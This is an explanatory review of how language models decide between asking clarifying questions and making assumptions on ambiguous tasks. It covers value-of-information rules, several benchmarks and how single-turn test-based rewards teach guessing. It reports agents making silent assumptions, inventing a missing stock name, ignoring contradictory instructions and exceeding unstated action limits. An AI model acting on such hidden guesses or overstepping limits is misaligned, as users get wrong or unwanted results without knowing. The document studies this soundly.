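# Asking or Assuming: Training and Testing AI Models on Ambiguous Tasks

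## What is an ambiguous task, and what can a model do with one?

People give language models instructions in everyday language, which is often ambiguous or incomplete. An *ambiguous task* has wording with several interpretations, or *readings*, that call for different results. An *underspecified task* leaves out information the model needs to do the work correctly. In either case, the model can ask the user for clarification, or it can make an assumption and continue. Researchers study which of these models do and how training affects that choice. The question has become more pressing as models work as *agents*, using tools and taking many steps on their own, because a wrong assumption early on can spoil hours of later work.

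Suppose a user asks a model with access to a company's customer database to "leave inactive customers out of the monthly report". "Inactive" could mean that a customer has bought nothing for 90 days, or that they have closed their account. A customer who still has an account but last bought something six months ago would be left out under the first reading and included under the second. Suppose also that a *hidden test*, a program the model cannot see, will check the finished report and accept only the 90-day version, though nothing in the user's request indicates that reading.

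### Three kinds of gap

A request can look clear and still have several readings. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses questions that people had typed into Google. One was when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has two correct answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Annotators found more than one answer for over half of the questions in the development and test sets, and they often noticed the ambiguity only after reading Wikipedia. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. By that definition, the word "inactive" would not make a request ambiguous if the customers without a recent purchase were the same ones who had closed their accounts.

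Missing information is a different problem, because no reading of the request supplies it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The baseline model made up the answer "Apple" and added Apple's stock. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that stock too but left Apple's on the list. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, distinguishes ambiguous requests, where each reading leads to a potentially complete answer, from underspecified ones, which nobody can solve without first getting the missing information.

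*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task formally as a set of variables with constraints between them. The task is underspecified when the known facts leave more than one possible value for what the user wants to know. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of unknown variables whose values would settle the answer in every case. In one example, somebody is thinking of an animal that can swim, which could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Here *k* is 3 because the model may need to know whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If the model first learns that the animal has gills, it needs no more questions, since only the shark has them.

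Instructions can also contradict each other. In an example from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the prompt requires an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out the conflict and asked which version the user wanted. Such conflicts also occur outside benchmarks. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of the files in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project, confirmed 16 cases, including a file that specifies two different folders for new components.

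Software engineers used the same three categories long before language models existed. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) lists incompleteness, inconsistency and ambiguity as the main defects of written requirements. The categories overlap, however. *HiddenLens* classifies "the system shall respond quickly" as ambiguous, because two people can agree to it and mean different speeds, whereas *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) classifies a question about "quick pit stops" as missing information, because nobody gave a threshold in seconds. "Inactive" could fit either category, and the choice probably doesn't matter much. The model needs to know whether the alternatives lead to different results, and where it can find out which is right.

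### Who has the answer

The missing information may be something only the user knows, or it may be in a file. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants a later flight. Only the passenger can say what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the booking system. One agent sensibly asks what "later" means but also asks the passenger for the ticket number, which stalls the task. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight.

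Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of cases it was in the environment (the state of the system, the company's policy, whether an action was allowed), and in 10.9% it was with the user. Customer service comes with good databases and written policies, so the split may well be less lopsided elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that models shouldn't treat every uncertainty as a reason to ask the user.

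For the monthly report, then, the model should first look for evidence of what "inactive" means. Last month's report may have come with a script that filters on the date of the last purchase, which would be decent evidence for the 90-day reading. Looking can also make a clear request ambiguous. In an example from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that deal with users, "return the shirt I bought last week" seems clear until the agent opens the order history and finds several shirts. Likewise, "inactive" becomes ambiguous when the model finds a database with one column for the last purchase and another for the date of closure.

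### What the model can do about it

The model can make a *silent assumption*. It removes the closed accounts, hands over the file and writes "Here is the monthly report without inactive customers." A user who meant 90 days will find out only by checking the rows. In a similar case from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the agent takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. The damage depends on what the user does next. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who relies on public transport and might book accommodation from a travel plan before discovering that it assumes a car.

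When a model's response doesn't mention an ambiguity, it is hard to tell whether the model noticed it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into those that asked a question, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no recognition of a gap. The last group includes both models that missed the ambiguity and models that noticed it but didn't mention it, although the two would presumably need different remedies.

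A *flagged assumption* is the same choice, stated openly. The user gets the report with a note underneath: "I counted customers with closed accounts as inactive. If you meant customers with no purchase in 90 days, tell me and I'll redo it." The user spends a few seconds reading the note, and if the guess was right, the work is done. *ClarEval* lists "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the agent has bypassed clarification. That seems too strict for a report that the model can redo in a minute, but about right for an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing every customer on the list.

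A *clarifying question* lets the user choose the meaning, such as "Does inactive mean no purchase in 90 days, or a closed account?" The wording matters, because the user can't tell from "Can you provide more details?" which details are missing. Timing matters too. Song and colleagues record separately whether an agent asks before its first answer, after it, both or never. An agent that delivers a draft and then asks has at least given the user something to look at. *Over-asking* means asking questions that are unneeded, irrelevant or not worth the user's time, such as which font to use in the report.

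The model can also answer several readings at once, here by producing two files, each labelled with the definition it uses. Saparina and Lapata train models to do this. Given the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write two database queries, one that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers, each under a sentence that explains the reading. They cap the list at five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. The method works for outputs that a user can compare side by side, but not for actions, since an agent cannot both cancel a booking and keep it.

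Finally, the model can decline: "I can't produce this report without knowing which customers count as inactive." *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must choose between using a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and acknowledging that it cannot answer. Declining makes sense when there is nobody to ask and a wrong guess would do harm, but for a monthly report it is mostly unhelpful.

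### How training rewards a response

*Reinforcement learning* partly determines which of these habits a model picks up. The model attempts a task, something assigns the attempt a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The habits the model learns therefore depend heavily on what assigns the reward.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a *checker*, a program that scores the result without human judgment. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the method, explains that the checker typically compares the model's final answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The training recipe Tülu 3 introduced the term, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later made the approach popular. The approach costs little and needs no human annotation.

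DeepSeek-R1 combined such rewards with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, the checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and GRPO computes how far each attempt lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the model tries the customer report eight times and two attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model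 learns nothing from the group.

*Preference training* learns from people's choices between two responses to the same request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic form, in which a learned model of those preferences replaces the hand-written reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also covers methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), that skip this model and train directly on the comparisons. A person comparing two reports can read the note under the table as well as the table, so preference training can in principle reward a flagged assumption that a hidden test would ignore, though people may not prefer the flagged version.

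Either source of reward can be used with two training set-ups. In *single-turn training*, the model gets the task, answers without hearing from the user again, and receives its score. If it asks what "inactive" means, it gets no reply. In *multi-turn training*, it can exchange messages with a user before it is scored, so asking a question can lead to a better report.

Multi-turn training needs thousands of replies, which usually come from a *simulated user*, another language model that holds the hidden information and answers questions from it. Song and colleagues use one to test agents. In one of their tasks, a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use, and if the agent asks which apps the child uses, the simulated parent can answer that it is mostly YouTube. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether coding agents can draw out requirements from a simulated client that has the complete list. Another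 model checks that each of the client's replies is accurate and stays within what the agent asked, and acceptance tests then score the software. For the customer report, the simulated user's notes would contain the line "inactive means no purchase in 90 days", and the model would have to ask to get it.

### Passing the test and doing what the user meant

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) state in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that, ideally, a coding task's tests pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail every other solution. They reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and classified 141 as having tests that required something the instruction never stated. They repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding a short statement to the instruction, and discarded the other 22. In one task, two agent set-ups followed the instruction to fall back on the name of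 a directory and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample".

Older benchmarks had the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many task statements in the original SWE-bench had several valid interpretations, but the tests covered only one. In a later audit of 138 problems from the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower.

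A checker can also be too lenient. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which the limits on their actions, such as which files they could open, were vague or missing. Compared with full instructions, the agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the rate at which they stayed within the intended limits fell by 73.0 points. Some of the limits were never stated, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience, but a test that checked only the finished work would have missed nearly all of this behavior.

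In training, these mismatches affect the model's behavior as well as its score because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, reinforcement learning optimizes for what the checker rewards, not what its designer intended. If the user of the customer database meant closed accounts, a model that reports closed accounts still gets a reward of 0, and GRPO makes it less likely to give that report again.

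## When is a question worth its cost?

Even if we ignore the hidden test and care only about whether the user gets the report they meant, the model shouldn't always ask. A question takes up the user's time and may hold up the work, and it gains nothing if the model would have guessed right anyway. The standard tool for weighing this in decision theory is the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after getting an answer instead of deciding now.

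### The rule

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents as follows. The model has a *belief* $b$, which gives each possible reading $\theta$ a probability $b(\theta)$. A *utility* $U(\theta, a)$ measures how good action $a$ is if $\theta$ is what the user meant. If the model acts now, it should choose the action with the highest average utility, so the value of acting now is

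$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If the model asks question $q$ first and hears answer $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$, and it can choose the best action for that new belief. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

$$V_{\text{post}}(b, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y)$$

The value of information is the difference between the two, and the net value subtracts the cost $c$ of asking:

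$$\text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b, q) - V(b), \qquad \text{NetVoI}(q) = \text{VoI}(q) - c$$

The model asks the question with the highest net value, provided that value is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

For the customer report, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the 90-day reading and 0.4 to the closed-account reading. A correct report is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so acting on the likelier reading without asking has an expected value of 0.6. The user's answer would show which reading is right, so asking yields $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of the question. The value of information is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and the question is worth asking if $c$ is less than 0.4. The cost is in the same units as the report's value, so $c = 0.1$ means the user would give up a tenth of a correct report's value to avoid the question. *LHAW* divides this cost into the interruption, the time the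 work is stopped, and the trust a user loses in an agent that asks too much.

The value of information can't be negative before subtracting the cost of asking. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) gives this as a well-known result for perfect information, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for assistants that ask questions. The model can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do, with the same expected utility as before, so it gains only if some answer would change what it does. The proof assumes that the model updates its belief correctly, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

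Answers can also be useless. If one user in five replies "just go with your best guess", asking about the report yields $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 - c$, or $0.92 - c$. A later section covers how often real people reply like that.

### Flagged assumptions and higher stakes

Suppose the model instead delivers the 90-day report with a note about how it read "inactive". With probability 0.6 the report is right. With probability 0.4 the user writes back, at a cost of $d$, and then gets the right one. If users reliably do this, the flagged assumption yields

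$$0.6 + 0.4(1 - d) = 1 - 0.4d$$

Flagging beats asking when $0.4d < c$. With $c = 0.1$, flagging is better as long as a correction costs less than 0.25. It can be better even when a correction costs more than twice as much as a question, because only users who meant the other reading have to make a correction, while every user has to answer a question.

Flagging works less well if users don't reliably notice the note. If only half of the users who meant closed accounts notice it, and a correction subtracts 0.1, flagging yields $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.78$, while asking yields 0.9 if a question also subtracts 0.1. Producing both reports avoids this problem and yields 1 minus the user's trouble in picking the right file.

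Now suppose the request is to delete the inactive customers from the database, and a wrong deletion is worth −2. The model is as sure as before, but acting silently now yields $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2$, so an answer is worth 1.2 more than guessing. A sensible model would decline, which yields 0, rather than guess, but an answer is still worth 1 more than declining. A question with a cost of 0.5 is therefore not worth asking for the report but well worth asking for the deletion. A note afterwards is little use here because it doesn't restore the deleted records.

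### Why not ask until the model is sure?

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask until the model's confidence passes a threshold, or until its *entropy* falls below one. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

The entropy over possible readings of a request is 1 bit when two readings are equally likely, about 0.97 bits when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and zero when one reading is certain. The *information gain* of a question is the expected drop in entropy from its answer.

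Suppose the model also doesn't know whether the user will open the report in Excel or Google Sheets, at even odds, and the file works in both. Asking about the program removes one bit of uncertainty and asking about "inactive" removes 0.97, so a rule that maximises information gain asks about the program first, even though the answer wouldn't change the report. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information reduces to information gain when the only reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true reading. That reward doesn't depend on how useful the report is to the user.

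*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction. An agent has to make a plan, but only a human operator knows some of the facts. A solver calculates how much worse the plan can turn out if the agent doesn't learn a given fact. The benchmark also includes "twins", control facts that don't change the plan. This makes it possible to calculate whether a question was worth asking without relying on annotators' opinions.

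Thresholds also don't account for the stakes. At 60% confidence, a model with a 90% threshold asks about both the report and the deletion, and one with a 50% threshold asks about neither. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games in which each question lowers the score by 0.05. A correct answer adds 1 in the animal game and 10 in the medical game. In the animal game, their value-of-information method correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, at 55% confidence, whereas a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17. In the medical game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation. These are two chosen examples, but they show the mechanism well.

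### Agents that do the calculation

Dong and colleagues apply the rule by prompting a language model to assign probabilities to the possible intents, simulate answers to multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and re-estimate the probabilities after each simulated answer. The method needs no training. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games, on choosing a flight for a user with hidden preferences, and on online shopping requests from which they had removed details. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's confidence reached a tuned threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

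Its results depend on the price of a question, as a comparison on the combined guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash makes clear:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
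| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The last row is surprising because, with accurate beliefs, the rule should on average never do worse than not asking, since it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. They describe the method as free of parameters, which is true of the threshold, but somebody still has to specify what a question costs and how bad a mistake is, and users rarely do.

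Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR also accounts for corrections a user may make after the model has acted. In their question-answering tests, REVOIR generates five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each against the conversation. It drafts several questions, simulates how a user with each meaning would reply, and estimates how good its answer would then be. It compares this estimate with the expected result of answering at once, including any later correction if the user can reply. This is much like the comparison between $1 - c$ and $1 - 0.4d$ above.

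The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from the AMBIGQA data. A simulated user was given the intended meaning, and another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. With the small Llama 3.1 8B and the largest word budget, REVOIR scored 0.553 after 5.6 questions, while a variant that maximised information gain scored 0.536 after 9.1 questions. The range was narrow, from 0.495 for answering directly to 0.619 for a model that already had the right answer and only reworded it. ReAct, which simply prompts the model to reason and then act, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about as good as REVOIR with a similar number of questions.

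The difference is clearer when the user can correct the answer. On the same budget, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections per conversation, scoring 0.562. A method that asked until entropy was low increased its questions from 3.9 to 9.9 and still needed about two corrections. It could not account for the possibility that a correction might burden the user less than a question.

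The second test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a simulated household for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions for this purpose satisfied about 44% while asking roughly five times as many, and even a policy of always asking scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

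Ordinary reasoning didn't produce the same behavior. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The models apparently use the extra reasoning to improve their answer under the interpretation they have picked, and little of it to consider whether to check that interpretation.

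Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, outscored all the methods that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise the extra length, so the model lost little by covering several interpretations of a question.

Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can fail when two answers are useful only together. Suppose that "inactive" and "delete" each have two equally likely meanings, independent of each other, and that a correct action is worth 1, any mistake −2, and declining 0. After one answer, the model still has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so guessing is worth −0.5 on average and it should decline. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and a model that looks one question ahead asks neither, even though the two answers together are worth 1.

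### How people weigh it

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people follow a similar rule. In their first experiment, 125 participants chose how to respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The customer either almost certainly preferred one kind or was equally likely to prefer either, and there were two or four options of each kind. People asked more often when they were unsure of the preference, but only when there were four options of each kind. With two of each, more of them listed everything, which is sensible because covering both readings took almost no extra effort.

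In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask after an instruction like "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The number of cabinets varied from one to three, and in other scenarios a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100 compared with none. More uncertainty didn't raise it further, but it did make people less willing to act. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4.5 points.

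Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model to the first experiment that assumes people ask when their *expected regret* is high. Expected regret is how much they can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information, so it equals the value of a perfect answer (0.4 for the customer report). The model fitted better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the cost of the alternatives. Higher stakes make an answer more valuable under this rule, and replacing the report with a deletion in the running example triples the answer's value. In the second experiment, though, people's ratings seem to respond to the stakes less than the rule would suggest. The experiments also never varied the cost of asking, so they don't show how people treat $c$.

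### When to ask

So far the model has made its choice before doing any work. An agent on a long task can ask at any point, and an answer loses value as the agent builds on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, write this as a bound:

$$\text{VoI}_d(t) \le \text{VoI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the kind of information that is missing, $t$ is the moment the answer arrives, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on that information. If half of the actions depended on it, at most half of the original value is left.

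They measured the loss on 84 task variants from LHAW. LHAW starts from a complete task, has a language model mark the pieces of information in it, and deletes one or two. A piece can belong to the goal (what to produce), the constraints (what counts as a "top" customer), the input (which database to use) or the context (who "the team" is). Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. LHAW classes the gap as outcome-critical if they always fail, divergent if only some attempts succeed, and benign if they reliably fill it in themselves. Asking about a benign gap is worth almost nothing, even though information is missing.

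Gulati and colleagues supplied the deleted information themselves at fixed points in the run, so the results don't depend on whether the agent noticed it was missing. They tested four models on three benchmarks, in more than 6,000 runs. One of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, consists of short tasks with external tools. The figures below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

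| Missing information | Given at start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

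On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helps a lot at the start of a run but not at all by 70% of the way through. In one task, the user wanted data in a form suited to a spreadsheet, but without clarification the agents produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. By the halfway point, two of the three agents had built steps on the JSON that they had to throw away. Information about the input stays somewhat useful for longer, partly because an agent can explore a database and find the right table itself.

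Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer past the midpoint of a task is worse than no answer, but only some of the table supports this. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through was still much better than none. The goal row for MCP-Atlas rests on just 18 combinations of task and model, and in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, the tasks were so hard that timing made little difference. Asking about the goal first looks like sound advice, but the exact cut-offs don't look dependable.

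They also let three models, now about a year old, decide for themselves whether to ask questions in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. The prompt warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions against 3%) despite asking less and later, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how useful they were.

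### Several agents and one person

When a person has many agents running at once, the downside of a question includes the delay it causes to the other agents waiting for that person. *JarvisBench* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of interruptions for each task and measures burden by more than the number of questions.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a simplified model to work out when agents should ask a person for information. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period, it can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can have a question pending with the person while it does either. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

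The first result is that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner than an agent without any, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer but not while it searches. In one numerical example, the records contain the information half the time and the person is available half the time. Adding one unit of independent work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person ends up answering rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

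The second result is that no score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the right order. Task A is urgent, and its missing information is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B is less urgent, and the probability that its information is there is only 0.1. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. Now add task C, which is even less urgent and which only the person can resolve. Answering B first now has the lower expected cost, 7.360 compared with 7.650, although nothing about A or B has changed. A's missing information will probably turn up in the records while the person answers B, which leaves the person free to answer C.

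Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. If neither task can progress without the person's answer, the cost of the delay is the lower of the two urgency weights times the expected wait. For example, with weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, at a cost of 2. Across 864 simulated cases, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and it was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking. In a small trial, language-model agents used the policy to choose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, it reduced cost by 11.2% compared with a version that ignored the queue, though the saving varied widely between the ten runs. When searching was expensive but the person was always available,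 it saved nothing.

In the model, agents never proceed on a guess. An agent that guesses and flags its assumption would need to join the queue only if the assumption turned out to be wrong, so this option could be most useful when many agents are waiting for the same person. Wang and colleagues list guessing, with the risk of having to redo the work, as an extension they have not yet studied.

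## Why does a single-turn checker teach models to guess?

Nobody answers questions in single-turn training, so a model that asks what "inactive" means ends its attempt without a report and gets a reward of 0. Asking is worth $1 - c$ to the user, but the checker scores it as if $c$ were 1, however small $c$ really is.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the customer report. Five leave out customers with no purchase in 90 days, three leave out closed accounts, and two ask the user which reading is meant. The checker gives 1 to a report that matches the reading its tests use and 0 to everything else. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.5 if the tests use the 90-day reading and 0.3 if they use the closed-account reading. The last column below assumes that the tests use the 90-day reading in 60% of such tasks.

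| Attempt | Number | Reward minus average, 90-day tests | Reward minus average, closed-account tests | Expected value at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day report | 5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.18 |
| Closed-account report | 3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.02 |
| Question | 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.42 |

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the values in the two middle columns but not their signs. The questions then get −1 under the 90-day tests and about −0.65 under the closed-account tests.

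A single-turn checker discourages asking whichever reading the tests use, and this doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. A question gets the lowest possible reward, so its reward is never above the group's average. It equals the average only when every attempt fails, for instance because the tests use a third reading that no attempt chose. Training therefore consistently discourages a model from asking, even when it has no idea which reading the tests use.

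Training also favors one reading over the other. Once the model has stopped asking questions, a 90-day report has an expected reward of 0.6 and a closed-account report 0.4, so training keeps shifting attempts toward the 90-day report. A model that always picks the 90-day reading passes 60% of the time, while one that picks each reading as often as the tests use it passes only 52%. Eventually, the model gives every user the 90-day report. In the same way, a model can learn which readings task authors usually have in mind, which helps only the users who have the same readings in mind.

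The reward doesn't reflect the stakes either. When the request was to delete the inactive customers, guessing at 60% confidence was worse than declining. An ordinary checker gives 0 for both a wrong deletion and declining, so guessing earns more reward on average at any confidence above zero.

Training affects flagged assumptions differently. Suppose that two of the five 90-day reports include a note explaining how the model read "inactive". If the tests check only the table, all five reports get the same reward, so GRPO won't favor the ones with notes. Notes could still become rarer by accident. If the model adds them mostly when it picks the less common reading, reports with notes will fail more often than reports without them, and training will discourage the notes along with the failed reports. A length penalty could also make notes rarer.

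### How often the instruction leaves the reading open

This matters only if training tasks are often ambiguous. Developers rarely publish their training tasks, so the best available figures come from benchmarks, which people have probably checked more carefully. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits coding attempts that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. An agent reads the instruction, looks for requirements the attempt may have missed, and writes a new test for each. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. A second agent then rejects tests of behavior the instruction doesn't ask for.

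When a requirement is only implied, Yao and colleagues use the models as a sample of readers. They treat the requirement as inferable if most models implement it without being told, and count the instruction as underspecified if more than half skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE (25.7%) had underspecified instructions, even though the benchmark's developers wrote its tasks from scratch and designed the tests to accept any valid implementation.

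One of the 29 concerns Textual, a Python toolkit for building text interfaces. The task is to stop a log window from jumping to the newest entry when the user has scrolled away, and to add a flag called `is_following_end`. The instruction doesn't define the flag. It could be true whenever the window shows the end of the log, or only when automatic scrolling is also switched on. The reference solution uses the second reading, but all 30 audited attempts used the first. Both readings are coherent, and one more sentence in the instruction would have made clear which was intended.

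The official tests, however, check the flag only with automatic scrolling on, where the two readings agree. All 30 attempts therefore passed, and training on this task would not penalise a model for its reading. Yao and colleagues' 25.7% measures how often instructions leave something open, not how often a checker rewards one reading over another. Their method assumes that official tests never require more than the instruction does. The figure could also be too high, because a model may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway. As they point out, when rewards are based on tests, a model earns no reward for behaviour that no test checks.

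SWE-Bench Pro provides better evidence about tests that do demand more. Dan and colleagues identified 141 tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a broader audit. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers classified 249 as broken. These totals include tasks with overly lenient tests or misleading instructions, so ambiguity accounts for only part of them.

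Stricter tests can make the problem worse. If somebody added Yao and colleagues' new test for `is_following_end` to a training checker, all 30 attempts would get 0, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. But if one attempt in a group of ten happened to use the reference reading, its reward would be three standard deviations above the average, and training would strongly reinforce a lucky guess. Yao and colleagues sensibly don't use such tests to fail attempts, and suggest using the tests to find instructions that need clarifying.

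The 30 identical readings also show that real attempts may vary less than the ten in the table above. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that coding models often repeat the same wrong reading on every attempt. This affected over 10% of the tasks in MBPP, 3% in HumanEval and 32% in LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that researchers generally assume to be well specified. A developer who looks for disagreement between attempts to find ambiguous tasks will miss these tasks, because every attempt makes the same assumption.

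### Deleting the unclear tasks

The usual remedy is to remove such tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the best-known case, in which 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each task, and the most severe rating counted. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 for the new benchmark.

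In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The behavior could have been a bug or intentional. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated. The warning had to exactly match wording that the library's maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see, so programming skill alone wasn't enough to pass.

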